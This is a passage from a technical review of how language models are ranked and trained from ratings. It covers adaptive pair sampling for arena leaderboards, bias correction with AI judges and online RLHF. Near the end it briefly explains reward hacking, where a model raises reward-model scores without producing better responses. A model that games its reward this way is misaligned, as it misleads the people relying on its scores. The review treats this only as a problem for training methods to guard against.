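Here e<sub>i</sub> is a column with a one in row i and zeros elsewhere. Fixing the zero point of the scale and then inverting the matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated scores.

Liu and colleagues summarise that uncertainty as a single number in two ways. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, and D-optimality maximises the determinant of I, which shrinks the region that plausibly contains all the scores. In the example, one more vote on X–Y would lower the sum of the variances by 0.25%, one on Y–Z by 0.93% and one on X–Z by 1.10%. The determinant would rise by 0.9%, 1.4% and 1.6% respectively, so X–Z is the best choice under both criteria.

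Sargent and colleagues also test a rule that weights each pair by 1/|u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>|, the inverse of the estimated gap, and picks a pair at random for one vote in ten.

| Rule | X–Y | Y–Z | X–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Variance reduction (Chatbot Arena, 2024) | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| Proximity, h = 200 | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Fisher information, either criterion | 0% | 0% | 100% |
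| Inverse gap | 78% | 11% | 11% |

Only the order of X and Y is still in doubt in this ranking. The 21-point gap between them has a standard error of 33, whereas Y's lead over Z is four times its standard error. A vote on X–Y would reduce the variance of the X–Y gap by 0.9%, compared with 0.3% for a vote on X–Z. Yet only the inverse-gap rule usually chooses X–Y. The other rules are designed to make scores or win rates precise, and Z's score is the least precise even though its rank is clear. A rule can therefore be good at improving the precision it targets but slow to settle the order.

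### How much the rules saved

To test their rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 recorded votes and then generated new votes from those scores. Estimating the table of pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairs. Estimating the scores, which determine the ranking, to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairs, a saving of about 5%. This saving is probably small because the rule targets uncertainty about individual pairs, while the scores already pool votes across pairs.

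Proximity sampling had a larger effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points and calculated the total variance of the models' scores, which A-optimality minimises. Proximity sampling with a well-chosen threshold gave a total variance 37% lower than uniform sampling at 10,000 votes and 32% lower at a million. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, uniform sampling would need about 59% and 46% more votes, respectively, to match proximity sampling.

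The threshold can also be too narrow. If a rule pairs models only with their closest neighbours, the estimated gap between the best and worst models is a sum of many small gaps, and the errors in those gaps accumulate. If the threshold is too wide, many votes are on pairs with a predictable winner. In a separate simulation, thresholds near 150 points gave the most accurate scores and ranking. With a 150-point gap, the stronger model wins about 70% of the time, and a vote still provides 83% as much information as a vote on an evenly matched pair.

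A new model has no score, so the proximity rule can't yet pair it with its neighbours. Wang and colleagues solve this with placement matches. The new model faces the model in the middle of the ranking several times, then the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. Placing it among fifty models takes about five rounds, or 50 votes at ten per round. A model only slightly better than the middle one may be put in the lower half by mistake, but it will then tend to beat the models there and finish near the top of that half, close to its correct position.

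These gains mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues replayed real votes. They took 1,093,875 decisive votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, used the first 20% to set initial scores, and let each method select from the rest in chronological order. With narrow thresholds, the proximity rule did no better than the Arena's original mix of pairs. It caught up only at a threshold of about 250 points, when it was using more than 56% of the votes. Beyond that, the rule needed slightly fewer votes than the original mix, reaching an error of about 3 Elo points with 66% of the votes instead of 75%.

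Part of the difference arises because the Arena already sampled unevenly, so the proximity rule was compared with an existing rule rather than with uniform sampling. The proximity rule could also select only from votes people had already cast, and many close pairs had few votes. Results got worse when the researchers required every model to have a minimum number of votes against the others already selected, because meeting that minimum meant including lopsided pairs. The test measures error against scores from the full record, so any method will look accurate once it has used most of that record.

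Sargent and colleagues tested a rule designed specifically to find the best model. After every vote, the rule identifies the models that could still be first. For nine votes in ten, it picks a random pair that includes at least one of those models, and for the tenth it picks any pair. With ten models and 10,000 votes, this raised the share of runs that correctly certified the best model from 38% under uniform sampling to 52%. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so chance alone would not easily produce an improvement of 14 percentage points.

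The experiment used real prompts and responses, but a reward model, a program that scores responses, decided each comparison instead of human voters. The same two responses always produced the same verdict, so all the noise came from differences between prompts. Human voters would also disagree with one another, so certifying the best model would probably take more votes under either rule.

### Sampling for several goals at once

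A single ranking hides differences between kinds of work. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. Someone choosing a model for several purposes may prefer a shortlist to a ranking.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, define such a shortlist as the models that no other model beats on every goal, known as the Pareto frontier. In their method, each vote judges one pair on one goal. Every undecided model faces random opponents on every goal, which gives it a Borda score for each. By the end of round m, each undecided model has had

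$$n_m = 2 \cdot 4^m \ln\frac{4Kdm^2}{q}$$

votes on each goal, where K is the number of models, d is the number of goals and q is the permitted probability of failure. The method then settles a model's status if its gap is larger than about 2<sup>1−m</sup>. For a model outside the frontier, the gap is the smallest lead, across the goals, that its strongest rival has over it. For a model on the frontier, it is roughly the smallest difference that the votes must confirm before the method can safely set the model aside.

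Suppose three models have these Borda scores:

| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Y beats Z by 0.35 on coding and by 0.50 on writing, so Z's gap is 0.35. X belongs on the frontier only because it leads Y by 0.05 on coding, so both X and Y have a gap of 0.05. If the estimates match these true scores and q is 5%, the threshold falls to 0.25 in the third round, after 1,072 votes per model on each goal, and the method rejects Z. X and Y continue until the sixth round, when each has about 80,000 votes per goal. The total is about 322,000 votes, compared with 480,000 if Z had continued to the end.

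These numbers are so large because the formula has to guarantee success in unfavourable cases. In the researchers' tests, which used the same 5% setting, the method never returned a wrong frontier. A less cautious formula could probably stop sooner and still meet the 5% limit.

Shan and colleagues also drew votes at random from three collections of recorded comparisons. The clearest test of adaptivity compares their method with a version that never drops a model, which needed 4 to 16.5 times as many votes. Sampling all pairs evenly and fitting a Bradley-Terry model needed 1.2 to 18 times as many votes as their method, but this baseline used a stopping threshold designed for Borda scores, so the choice of pairs doesn't fully explain the ratio.

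The collections are small for this purpose. The one for models that search the web had 4,305 votes, or about 17 for each combination of model pair and goal. The simulation treats the win rate in those votes as the true rate, so it counts chance differences as real ones. That could easily make the gaps between models look wider than they are, which would favour a method that drops models early.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

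Adaptive sampling can change the ranking even when votes are plentiful. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all these win rates, so the fitted scores depend on how the votes are divided among the pairs. If each pair gets a third of the votes, B finishes about 63 Elo points ahead of A. If A–B gets 90% of the votes and the other pairs get 5% each, A finishes about 27 points ahead of B. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not remove this difference.

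Inverse-propensity weighting removes this effect. The organisers record the probability π with which the rule chose each pair, and they count each vote 1/π times in the fit. Of the 1,000 votes in the example, the 900 on A–B count 1.11 times each, and the 50 on each other pair count 20 times each. Every pair then has a total weight of 1,000, and B finishes first again. Chiang and colleagues built this weighting into the Arena's scores for the same reason.

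Sargent and colleagues measured how much the correction matters by computing 90% confidence intervals for the gap between the two models in each of the 45 possible pairs of their ten models. The intervals should contain the true gap in 90% of runs. The table shows how often they did for the pair with the worst result.

| Sampling rule | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% |
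| Inverse gap | 50% | 87% |
| Extra weight for top models | 72% | 88% |
| Variance reduction (Chatbot Arena, 2024) | 88% | 88% |

All four rules chose a random pair for one vote in ten. The rule with extra weight for top models is a variant of a rule the Arena's team described in 2025, in which each model in the top 30% counts three times as much when pairs are selected. The 2024 rule did well without weighting because it samples almost uniformly. The weighted results are also compatible with a true share of 90%, because with 1,000 runs the share for a single pair varies by about one percentage point, and the lowest of the 45 shares will usually be a couple of points below the true value.

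The correction makes the estimates noisier. In the example, the 50 votes on a neglected pair count as much as the 900 on A–B, so random errors in those 50 votes affect the result much more. For estimating an average over the three pairs, the 1,000 uneven votes are only as informative as about 220 evenly spread ones. The added noise can therefore cancel out the votes saved by a highly selective rule.

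It also requires every pair to keep some chance of appearing. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance falls to zero, estimates of its win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate as total votes grow. Reserving one vote in ten for random pairs prevents this. With ten models, each of the 45 pairs then has at least a 1 in 450 chance of appearing in each vote. Each pair therefore gets at least about 22 of every 10,000 votes, and a single vote can count up to 450 times.

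### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An adaptive rule saves votes only if someone can tell when to stop collecting them. A rank set is the range of ranks that the votes still allow for a model. If the votes show that three of ten models are better than a given model and five are worse, its rank must be four or five. These sets can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model on the Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank set of 1 to 29.

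Ordinary rank sets and the intervals of Sargent and colleagues are valid only for a single check on a date fixed in advance. Repeated checks raise the error rate, as they do for a single pair. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the models' rank sets 200 times. The sets were supposed to be wrong in 5% of runs, but they were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

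Anytime-valid methods avoid this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and, before each vote on A and B, stakes 12% of their money on A at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.12 and a loss by 0.88. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The organisers can therefore check after every vote and declare A better once the gambler reaches $20.

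If A wins 56% of the time, the money grows by about 0.7% per vote in the long run and reaches $20 after roughly 415 votes. If A won only 51% of the time, the same stake would lose money because it would be too large for such a small advantage. Since the organisers don't know the win rate in advance, Khosravi and Huo average the money held by five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In the worst case, the other four lose everything and the best gambler has to reach $100 to bring the average to $20, which takes about 640 votes at a 56% win rate.

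A full ranking needs stronger evidence for each pair because it has more chances to be wrong. Ten models produce 90 statements of the form "A is better than B". The simplest correction multiplies the target by 90, from $20 to $1,800, which takes about 1,040 votes for a 56% pair with the best stake. Khosravi and Huo's method can need less evidence because many combinations of those statements contradict each other. It lists every possible order of the models, including ties, and discards an order when the gamblers betting against it have won enough on average. Each model's rank set then contains the ranks it has in the remaining orders.

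This lets organisers stop rating a model as soon as they know, for example, whether it is in the top three. Dropping the model doesn't affect the guarantee, as long as the decision is based only on past results. Organisers who check the results only once lose little by using this method. At a planned check halfway through, it confirmed about as many differences as the best ordinary method.

Khosravi and Huo's method applies when every model still under test gets a score on the same items, so it would suit raters who score each model's answers to a shared set of prompts. It doesn't cover head-to-head votes. For those, they cite work by Gu and colleagues that gives anytime-valid rank sets for adaptively chosen pairs, using the simpler correction. The betting argument still holds for these votes because each bet comes after the choice of pair and before the vote.

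### When adaptive sampling is worth it

Identifying weak models early and collecting no more votes on them saved the most votes. In eight simulated sets of models of varying difficulty, Shan and colleagues found that the version without elimination took between 1.25 and 111 times as many votes as the version with it. When they made every model outside the frontier equally hard to rule out, the two versions performed almost identically. This matches the active bound for fixed quality, which also gives no saving when every item is equally close to the boundary.

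Tests on automatically scored benchmarks show a similar pattern. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that active selection helped more when the gap between the top methods was larger.

The goal matters as much as the gaps between models, because finding the best model doesn't require most of the ranking. In the Chatbot Arena data that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines, GPT-4 won more than half its comparisons with each of the other selected models, although the remaining results did not fit a single consistent order. Those inconsistencies, some of which may be chance results from pairs with few votes, wouldn't prevent a search from finding the best model.

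With a small budget, adaptive rules also have little data to work with. After 1,000 votes spread evenly over fifty models, each model has about 40 votes, and its score has a standard error of at least 55 Elo points. A rule that pairs models within 150 points of each other would still choose many of its pairs by chance. It could avoid matching the strongest models with the weakest, but the scores would be too imprecise to show which of the leaders were truly close. Uniform sampling is a reasonable start, and Wang and colleagues used random pairs for about the first two weeks of their platform.

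### No test included drift

All of these simulations treat each model's quality as fixed. Chiang and colleagues generated votes from one set of scores, and Shan and colleagues drew votes from a whole record regardless of date. Sargent and colleagues assume that the population of prompts and preferences doesn't change. They leave shifting preferences to future work, as Shan and colleagues do with arenas where new models keep arriving. Wang and colleagues' replay comes closest to testing drift, because it used real votes in chronological order. But it compared the results with a single score per model from the full record, so detecting a change in a model couldn't improve a rule's result.

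Some of the rules would probably react slowly to such a change. Under Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule, a pair with 10,000 votes comes up about a thousandth as often as an equally close pair with 100. If a developer replaces one of the models without changing its name, the old votes keep the pair rare when new votes are needed. Shan and colleagues' method permanently drops the models it rejects, but Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm brings rejected items back for trial periods.

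The statistical guarantees also change meaning when quality drifts. An anytime-valid method keeps its conclusion that A is better than B even if B later overtakes A. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for how often each pair appeared but does not discount older votes, so its estimates lag behind a changing win rate, as a plain average does.

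## Studies that combine human ratings with AI judges

A good sampling rule reduces the number of votes needed, but people still have to cast them. An AI judge is a model that predicts which response people would prefer. It can compare thousands of pairs of responses for the price of a few expert ratings, but its predictions may be biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. Researchers therefore keep some human ratings and use them to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. These methods estimate how well a model performs overall, not how good each response is.

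### Why a judge can't simply replace people

A fairly accurate judge can still rank models badly. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) treated Llama-3-70B's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as the answer key and scored ten leading models against it. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

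This happens partly because a model loses points under such a judge when it is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a test has two options per question, the judge gets 80% right, and two better models get those same questions right plus some others. A model with a true score of 90% agrees with the judge on the 80% they both get right and the 10% they both get wrong, so it scores 90%. A model with a true score of 95% shares only 5% of wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 85%.

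A judge that matches 85% of human verdicts can still misstate a win rate by up to 15 percentage points, so in the worst case it can put two models in the wrong order even if their true win rates are almost 30 points apart. How the errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, the order of the models on MMLU hardly changed.

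### Correcting one win rate

Prediction-powered estimation combines many judge predictions with a few human ratings. For a comparison of models A and B, let H be 1 if a person prefers A's response and 0 otherwise, and let G be the judge's prediction of H. The estimate of A's win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{average of } G}_{\text{unrated prompts}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } (H - G)}_{\text{rated prompts}}$$

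Suppose the judge picks A on 62% of 10,000 unrated prompts. On another 400 prompts, which people have also rated, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 55% of the time. The judge's rate is 6 points too high on the rated prompts, so we subtract 6 points from 62% and estimate that people would pick A 56% of the time. The estimate adds the judge's average on the unrated prompts and subtracts its average on the rated ones, so the judge's bias cancels on average, however large it is. This works only if the rated prompts are a random sample of the same population as the unrated ones.

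Subtracting a poor judge's predictions can add more noise than it removes. The remedy is to multiply G by a weight λ in both places. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and a weight of zero ignores the judge. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of a single human vote, n is the number of prompts with human ratings, N is the number of prompts the judge has rated (including those n), and ρ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and human votes. The judge can predict a share ρ² of the variance in votes, which averages out over all N prompts, while the rest averages out only over the n human ratings.

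For a nearly even pair, a judge that is equally accurate whichever model wins has a correlation of 2a − 1 with human votes, where a is the share of individual votes it agrees with. The table shows how many human votes it takes to rank a 56% pair by the earlier standard, which required 730 votes without a judge. These counts assume an unlimited supply of unrated prompts.

| Judge's agreement with votes | Correlation ρ | Human votes at full weight (λ = 1) | Human votes at the best weight |
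|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,170 | 700 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 880 | 610 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 580 | 470 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 290 | 260 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 150 | 140 |

At full weight, a judge with less than 75% agreement makes the ranking more expensive than using no judge at all.

### Limits on the savings

Disagreement between people limits how many human votes even an ideal AI judge can save. A judge that gave the exact share of people who would prefer A on every prompt still couldn't reliably predict a single vote, because that depends on who casts it. For an evenly matched pair, the square of the judge's correlation with single votes (ρ²) is twice the rate at which two people agree, minus one. If people agreed 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders did, ρ² would be 0.42, and the 730 votes would fall to about 420 at best.

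Dorner and colleagues prove that, when human and judge verdicts are both binary and people rate a random sample, no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate can make each human rating worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) ratings. They also show that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the human ratings.

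For example, a model may answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly while the judge misjudges 100 of the answers. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it also rejects 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the saving is at most 44%.

This limit is less relevant to close head-to-head contests. A model that wins 56% of its comparisons "succeeds" 56% of the time, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. A judge can therefore save more than half the votes on such a pair, but by the formula for ρ, it must agree with people more than about 85% of the time. In Dorner and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' majority verdicts as the truth, the possible saving came close to half for some of the six models but never reached it. On MMLU, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged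 the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It increased somewhat when the judge reported probabilities instead of firm answers, but was still below half when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to a reference result than a small set of expert labels did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but its performance varied more between collections.

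### Planning the number of human ratings

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study in two stages. The judge first rates N outputs, and people then rate a random sample of n of them. If a study without a judge would need n* human ratings, then one with a judge reaches the same precision when

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

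In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. With 400 judge ratings, 93 are needed. As the number of judge ratings grows, the number of human ratings needed approaches a floor of n*(1 − ρ²), which here is 60, so going beyond 2,000 judge ratings would save at most five human ones. If ρ² is only 0.1, extra judge ratings hardly help. With n* at 100, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

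The organisers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study or earlier data, and overestimating it leaves the study short of ratings. If the true ρ² in Kim's example were 0.4, the 65 human and 2,000 judge ratings would be worth about 106 human ratings instead of 200. A small pilot can produce such an overestimate. If the true correlation is 0.6, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06. The results would be compatible with correlations from about 0.47 to 0.73, which means the 56% pair could need anywhere from 350 to 570 votes. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's agreement with people. It also reports that choosing which outputs people label can make this measurement up to 41% more precise than random selection.

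When a judge is more reliable on some kinds of output than others, people should rate a larger share of the kinds it judges less reliably. Kim considers 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Using the same sampling rate for both groups would take about 101. The saving from dividing the ratings this way reached 12.9% when the ρ² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

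Kim's formula leaves open how many judge ratings to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, choose both numbers together to minimise the error for a given budget. If the judge is well calibrated, so that its predictions need no rescaling, the best share of judged prompts to send to people is

$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}}$$

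where c<sub>G</sub> is the cost of a judged prompt and c<sub>H</sub> the cost of a human rating. If the result is above 1, the judge isn't worth using.

Suppose a human rating costs $86, as in GDPval, and a judged prompt costs $1, including generating both models' responses. If ρ² is 0.36, people should rate about 14% of the judged prompts. Matching the precision of 730 human votes then takes about 505 human votes and 3,500 judged prompts, which together cost $47,000 instead of $63,000. The judged prompts have to be new ones, however, and GDPval has only 220 tasks.

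The active version of the method sends a prompt to people more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it. The best probability of sending a prompt is proportional to the judge's typical error on that kind of prompt, up to a maximum of 1. Inverse-propensity weighting keeps the uneven sampling from biasing the result.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The active version needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required to estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points. But both raters were AI models. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, supplied the cheap ratings, and the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced the human vote. Gemma had been trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs. A single person's vote would be harder to predict than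 that majority, so the saving would probably be smaller with human votes.

A second test used human labels of whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the source. Using a judge helped here too, but choosing prompts by the judge's uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random. The judge's estimates of its own errors were too poor to show where human ratings would help most.

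### Ranking many models with a judge

A ranking needs this correction for every pair of models, including pairs that an adaptive sampling rule seldom shows. Sargent and colleagues combine the correction with inverse-propensity weighting in a method called PP-Rank. For each pair i and j, the method in effect estimates

$$\hat p_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\,\overline{f_{ij}} + \text{weighted average of } (Y - \lambda_{ij} f_{ij})$$

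Here f<sub>ij</sub> is the judge's predicted chance that people prefer i, and Y is the human vote. The first average is over unrated prompts, and the second is over the human votes on the pair, with inverse-propensity weights. The method then fits Bradley-Terry scores to these corrected win rates, counting every pair equally.

The weights λ<sub>ij</sub> come from the data and minimise the sum of the scores' variances. A pair gets a low weight if the judge predicts its votes badly. The weights average close to one for a perfect judge and close to zero for a useless one. With enough votes, the sum of the variances can't be larger with the judge than with human votes alone.

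The main test used the earlier set-up of ten models and 10,000 votes, and added 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. The judge's score was the average of ten AI models' scores. The votes again came from a reward model, not people, and close scores counted as ties. Adding the judge raised the success rate for certifying the best model from 52% to 74% under the same targeted sampling rule.

A separate set of 1,000 runs used the greedy rule, which mostly picks pairs from the current top five.

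| Result | Votes only | Votes and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average number of places in a rank set | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Runs that recovered the exact order | 29% | 36% |

The squared error fell by 36%, about as much as it would have with 56% more votes. Under three other sampling rules, it fell by 30% to 34%. When the judge was used alone, the 90% confidence intervals for at least one pair of models never contained the true gap in scores, because the large number of predictions narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

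These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve with human voters, who are harder to predict than a reward model. If a real voter agreed with the reward model 80% of the time, and the disagreements were random, the judge's correlation with the votes would fall by 40%. By the formula for a single win rate, a 36% reduction in squared error would then shrink to about 13%. The reward model and the judges may also share biases that people lack. The researchers also tuned the judge's predictions on simulated votes from a fifth of the prompts, and a real platform would have to collect such votes from people.

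Sargent and colleagues also used the judge to reduce the cost of running the models. Always showing the two cheapest models would cost least, but a reliable ranking needs some votes on expensive pairs. Since a good judge makes the estimates more precise, the organisers can show those pairs less often and still reach the original precision. They tested this on fully synthetic data with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (the short pieces of text by which developers charge). A judge that knew the exact win probability on every prompt cut the cost of running the models by 53%. The saving fell to 14% when half of each prediction came from a bad predictor, and to 0.2% when all of it did. Every case used 5,000 human votes, so an organisation whose main expense is paying raters would save much less.

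Even with a judge, the organisers must keep showing people every pair. Sargent and colleagues' theorem that every pair must keep some chance of appearing also covers estimates that use a fixed judge, because only votes on a pair show how far the judge is off for it. If a pair got 100 of the first 10,000 votes but only 1,000 of the first million, the error in its correction would shrink about threefold, compared with tenfold if its share of the votes stayed constant. The exception is a judge that predicts every vote perfectly, which is impossible when people disagree. The theorem allows slower improvement when a pair's share of votes falls, and it concerns that pair's own win rate. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, votes on other pairs could help estimate that rate.

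### Applying an old correction to newer models

Estimating a judge's bias once and subtracting it from every new model's results can give wrong win rates, even if the judge's error rates never change. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of comparisons, whichever model people prefer. For an evenly matched pair, its errors cancel and its bias is zero. If a new model truly wins 70% of the time, the judge picks it on 62% of prompts (80% of its wins plus 20% of its losses). The old correction of zero would understate the new model's win rate by eight points.

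In this example, carrying over the judge's error rates instead of its bias gives the correct win rate. The judge's average equals 0.2 + 0.6θ, where θ is the true win rate, and solving for θ gives 70%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach, building a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. But those rates can change too. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour long answers and their own outputs. If the new model writes longer answers and the judge wrongly picks it in 30% of its losses instead of 20%, the judge's average rises to 65% and the method gives 75% instead of the true 70%.

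Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, organisers have to estimate the judge's bias afresh for each model. Checking whether an old correction still applies also takes many human ratings. For a judge with 80% agreement, detecting a six-point change in its bias takes about 580 ratings by the earlier standard, as many as estimating a 56% win rate from scratch with the same judge at full weight.

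Old corrections can still help if they have been stable. Suppose the judge's bias varied between comparable older models with a standard deviation of three points, and the new model is similar to them. The average old correction would then be as informative as about 220 fresh ratings. Assuming the new model is similar is risky, however, because it may differ from all its predecessors in ways that mislead the judge.

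Reusing a sampling plan from other models is safer than reusing a correction for the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues took their sampling rates from other pairs of models, and these rates saved more than rates estimated from the first 200 ratings of the new pair. They still corrected the judge with fresh ratings from the expensive rater, so unsuitable rates would have wasted money without biasing the result. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) similarly uses older models' results to choose which benchmark questions to give a new model. On two collections of benchmarks, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions, and the confidence intervals remained valid.

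Some methods correct the judge without any human ratings. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) compares several imperfect sources of labels to infer how often each is wrong. This requires the sources' errors to be independent after accounting for features of the task, such as its difficulty. AI judges that all favour long answers would violate that condition, and their agreement would look like accuracy. The paper recommends correcting with human labels when organisers can collect them and independence is doubtful.

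The AI judge can also change. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), replacing the judge is likely to shift absolute scores more than choices between two responses. Organisers who saved the responses that people rated can run the new judge on them and compute a new correction without collecting more ratings, as long as people's standards haven't changed.

If those standards do change, for example because voters start to prefer shorter answers, an unchanged judge's average score stays the same, and only new human votes can reveal the change. By contrast, when a developer improves a model, the judge's average can rise as soon as it scores the new responses, and old votes can still be used to correct the judge's bias if that bias hasn't changed.

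## Training experiments that choose which responses to rate

When a language model learns from ratings as they arrive, every update changes the responses that people will rate next. The ratings are used to improve later responses, not to rank existing ones as on a leaderboard. Both facts affect which responses are worth rating and how long a rating stays useful.

### The training loop

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback. The online version, which collects ratings while the model learns, repeats five steps:

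1. The language model writes several candidate responses to a prompt.
2. A rule chooses two of them.
3. A rater picks the better one. Researchers call the recorded choice a label, whether it comes from a person or from a program standing in for one.
4. Training adjusts the reward model, which scores responses, so that it predicts such choices better. If it scored the two responses 1.2 and 1.0, the Bradley-Terry formula gave the first a 55% chance of winning. If the rater chose the second, the update lowers the first score and raises the other.
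5. Training makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version.

Offline training instead uses the whole rating budget on responses from the original language model. It then fits the reward model once and uses it to train the language model, so none of the ratings cover the improved model's responses.

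A developer can also collect labels in rounds, as Bai and colleagues did with weekly updates in 2022. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, cite that work as evidence that periodic updates give better results than offline training. They add that shorter rounds help more but require more computing, because each round retrains both models from their starting points.

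### Why a reward model ages

A reward model is an approximation, and fitting it to labels makes it accurate on responses like the labeled ones. Suppose that quality depends only on length, and that responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words are worth 3, 4, 3 and 0 points. If the reward model can only fit a straight line, and its labels cover responses of 50 to 150 words, it will add about 2 points for every extra 100 words. The language model then learns to write longer responses. At 400 words, the reward model predicts about 9 points for a response worth 0.

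More labels on short responses would only measure the same slope more precisely. Labels on responses of 250 to 350 words would show that, at that length, each extra hundred words lowers the rating by two points. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, a fit to earlier responses stops being the best available fit as the language model changes, even with unlimited data.

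Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they learn from a limited number of labels, so they still make mistakes. If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of sixteen equally good responses is overrated by about 1.8 points on average. A language model trained to get high scores will produce more of these overrated responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) calls the result reward hacking, in which scores keep rising but the responses don't improve.

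One remedy is to keep adjusting the reward model to the language model's latest responses throughout training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that this sped up learning and improved results on a separate test set.

Labels that have aged in this way are less relevant to what the model writes now, but they stay accurate unless people's preferences change. If people preferred one 100-word response to another last month, they presumably still do. There is therefore no reason to throw old labels away, and when Asghari and colleagues train in rounds, they fit each new reward model to all the labels collected so far.

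### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested how many labels a developer can save by updating both models continuously and choosing pairs carefully. They simulated the human labels with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it scored both responses, converted the scores into a win probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a winner at random according to that probability. The language model in training was a much smaller Gemma model with nine billion parameters. It worked through up to 200,000 different prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

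An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. If it gives each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred, it may have learned that they are equally good, or its training data may have included nothing like them. To distinguish these cases, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The networks start from different random values and are trained on the same labels. Their predictions converge where there are many relevant labels, and a fixed part of each network helps keep the predictions apart where labels are lacking.

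For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that the first response in each pair would win, and the rule selects the pair whose predictions vary most. If all the networks predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero and the rule skips it. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

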